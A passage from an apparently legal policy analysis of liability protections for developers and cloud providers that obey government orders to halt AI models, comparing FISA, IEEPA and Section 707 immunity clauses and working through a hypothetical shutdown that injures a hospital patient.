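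The decision follows the text, but it leaves banks with lopsided incentives. The Treasury has penalized banks for collecting too little information about citizenship, while a bank that mistakenly shuts out a lawful customer may owe nothing. A cloud provider with the same liability protection would have good reason to cut off every customer a halt order might cover.

### Immunity for companies that assist surveillance

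After *The New York Times* revealed warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency in 2005, customers sued telephone companies for helping the agency. Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008. The same law created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government direct communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. A company cannot be sued for complying with a directive, and the government pays it the prevailing rate for its help. The company can also ask a special court to set the directive aside.

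Michigan Public (2026) reported that companies still had to turn over material after Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that existing directives stay in effect until they expire. The court had approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. The transition rules also preserve the companies' immunity for obeying those directives.

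| | Section 707 | IEEPA clause | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Acts resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance | Acts in reliance on the law, its regulations or official directions | Help given in accordance with a directive |
| Good faith | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Order later held invalid | Still protected | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Payment to the company | None | None | Prevailing rate for its help |
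| Status | Permanent, though most of the Act expires December 11, 2026 | In force, with no end date | Lapsed June 12, 2026; protection continues for existing directives |

The clause on invalid orders is the most useful part of section 707 to copy into an AI law. After the rulings against the CDC's cruise ship rules and the Title 42 expulsions, a company could reasonably worry that a halt order would not survive in court. With this clause, it could obey the order before a court ruled on it, without risking liability if the order was later found invalid.

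### One shutdown under four rules

Suppose the Secretary orders a cloud provider to suspend a customer's training run. To save time, the provider shuts down the customer's whole account, which also runs software that a hospital uses to check prescriptions. While the software is down, a doctor gives a patient two drugs that should not be combined, and the patient is badly injured. Two months later, a court rules that the Secretary had no authority to issue the order.

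The table assumes that each shield covers invalid orders and injuries to strangers.

| Rule | Customer sues over the lost training run | Patient sues; provider never checked what else the account ran | Patient sues; provider knew about the hospital and ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Probably fails, because of contract defenses | Can go ahead if state law gives the provider a duty to the patient | Can go ahead on the same condition |
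| Good-faith shield | Fails | Probably fails, since a careless mistake can be honest | Uncertain |
| Shield with an exception for gross negligence | Fails | Probably fails | Probably can go ahead |
| PREP-style immunity | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails, unless the provider had a wrongful purpose |

The customer probably loses under every rule, so a shield mainly saves the provider the cost of defending the suit. The choice of rule matters far more to the patient. All three shields probably block a claim for ordinary carelessness, even though the provider could have prevented the injury by checking the account first. Under PREP-style immunity, the patient could apply to a compensation fund if Congress had created one.

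A narrower shield would protect the company from liability for halting but still require it to carry out the halt with reasonable care. A court would ask whether the injury would have happened even if the company had carried out the halt carefully. The claim would fail if the hospital's software could not run without the halted model, but it could go ahead if the provider could easily have left the software running.

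A jury with months to think could blame a company for a decision it made in ten minutes, although courts applying negligence law take an emergency into account when they judge whether care was reasonable. Officials can also reduce the risk by making allowances for safety in the order. The CDC's first No Sail Order let ships do whatever was necessary to stay safe, and a halt order could likewise exempt hospital systems or allow a few hours to move them elsewhere. A provider could prepare by keeping a list of accounts on which people's safety depends.

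### Payment from the government

Neither the customer nor the patient could easily make the government pay for its mistake. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the United States, but it excludes suits over most policy judgments and over acts that officials perform with due care under a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. A developer could ask a court to lift an unlawful order, but winning would not normally compensate it for the lost months.

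The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Thompson sought compensation on this ground in the Agent Orange litigation but dropped the claim. A closer precedent for a halt is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

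A developer whose model was halted would probably lose for the same reason. It would still own the model and its chips, and could usually use the chips for other work. Courts also weigh how much value an order destroys and what the owner could reasonably expect, so a company with a single product would have a stronger case if a long halt ruined it. A company would have the best claim if officials took over its computers to run their own tests.

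An invalid order does not necessarily rule out a takings claim. In 2024 the Federal Circuit let landlords pursue one over the CDC's eviction moratorium, which the Supreme Court had already found probably exceeded the agency's authority. The landlords argued that the government had made them keep tenants on their property. A halt order is less like an occupation of property than the moratorium was, but a cloud provider that had to store a halted model for months without payment might make a similar argument.

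Congress could pay more than the Constitution requires. Paying developers for every halt would be a mistake, because it would make officials reluctant to act and reward companies whose models were dangerous. Paying a developer when a court finds the Secretary had no good grounds is easier to defend, because it would give the government a financial reason to check its evidence. The case for paying cloud providers and injured patients is stronger, because they usually did nothing to create the danger. After *Hercules*, Congress would have to promise the money explicitly and appropriate it.

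### Liability in AI proposals

The July FRONTIER Act's protection for safety verifiers does not help either a developer that obeys a halt order or its cloud provider, which the order could easily bind too.

Much of the wider debate over AI liability concerns harm from systems that are running. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers that publish technical information from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the same year, would make it easier to sue developers over harmful products. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for conduct that caused a smaller harm but risked a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

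A badly drafted compliance shield could undermine this kind of liability. If a model injured people in May and the Secretary halted it in June, the developer should not be able to use its compliance as a defense to claims over the May injuries. But the 2001 model health act denies protection to anyone who helped cause the emergency, and copying that exclusion could leave the developer unprotected even against claims over the halt itself. A better rule would protect the developer's decision to obey but not the conduct that led to the order.

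Congress would also have to decide whether a shield covers informal requests, such as the one that led OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Section 707 mentions only rules, regulations and orders, while the IEEPA clause extends to an "instruction" or "direction". Covering requests would help in the first hours of an emergency, before officials have written an order. But it would let officials avoid the hearing and written findings that a formal order requires. If only formal orders carried protection, a company worried about lawsuits would have a reason to ask for a formal order. The shield could cover a request for perhaps 48 hours, which would give the Secretary time to issue a provisional order.
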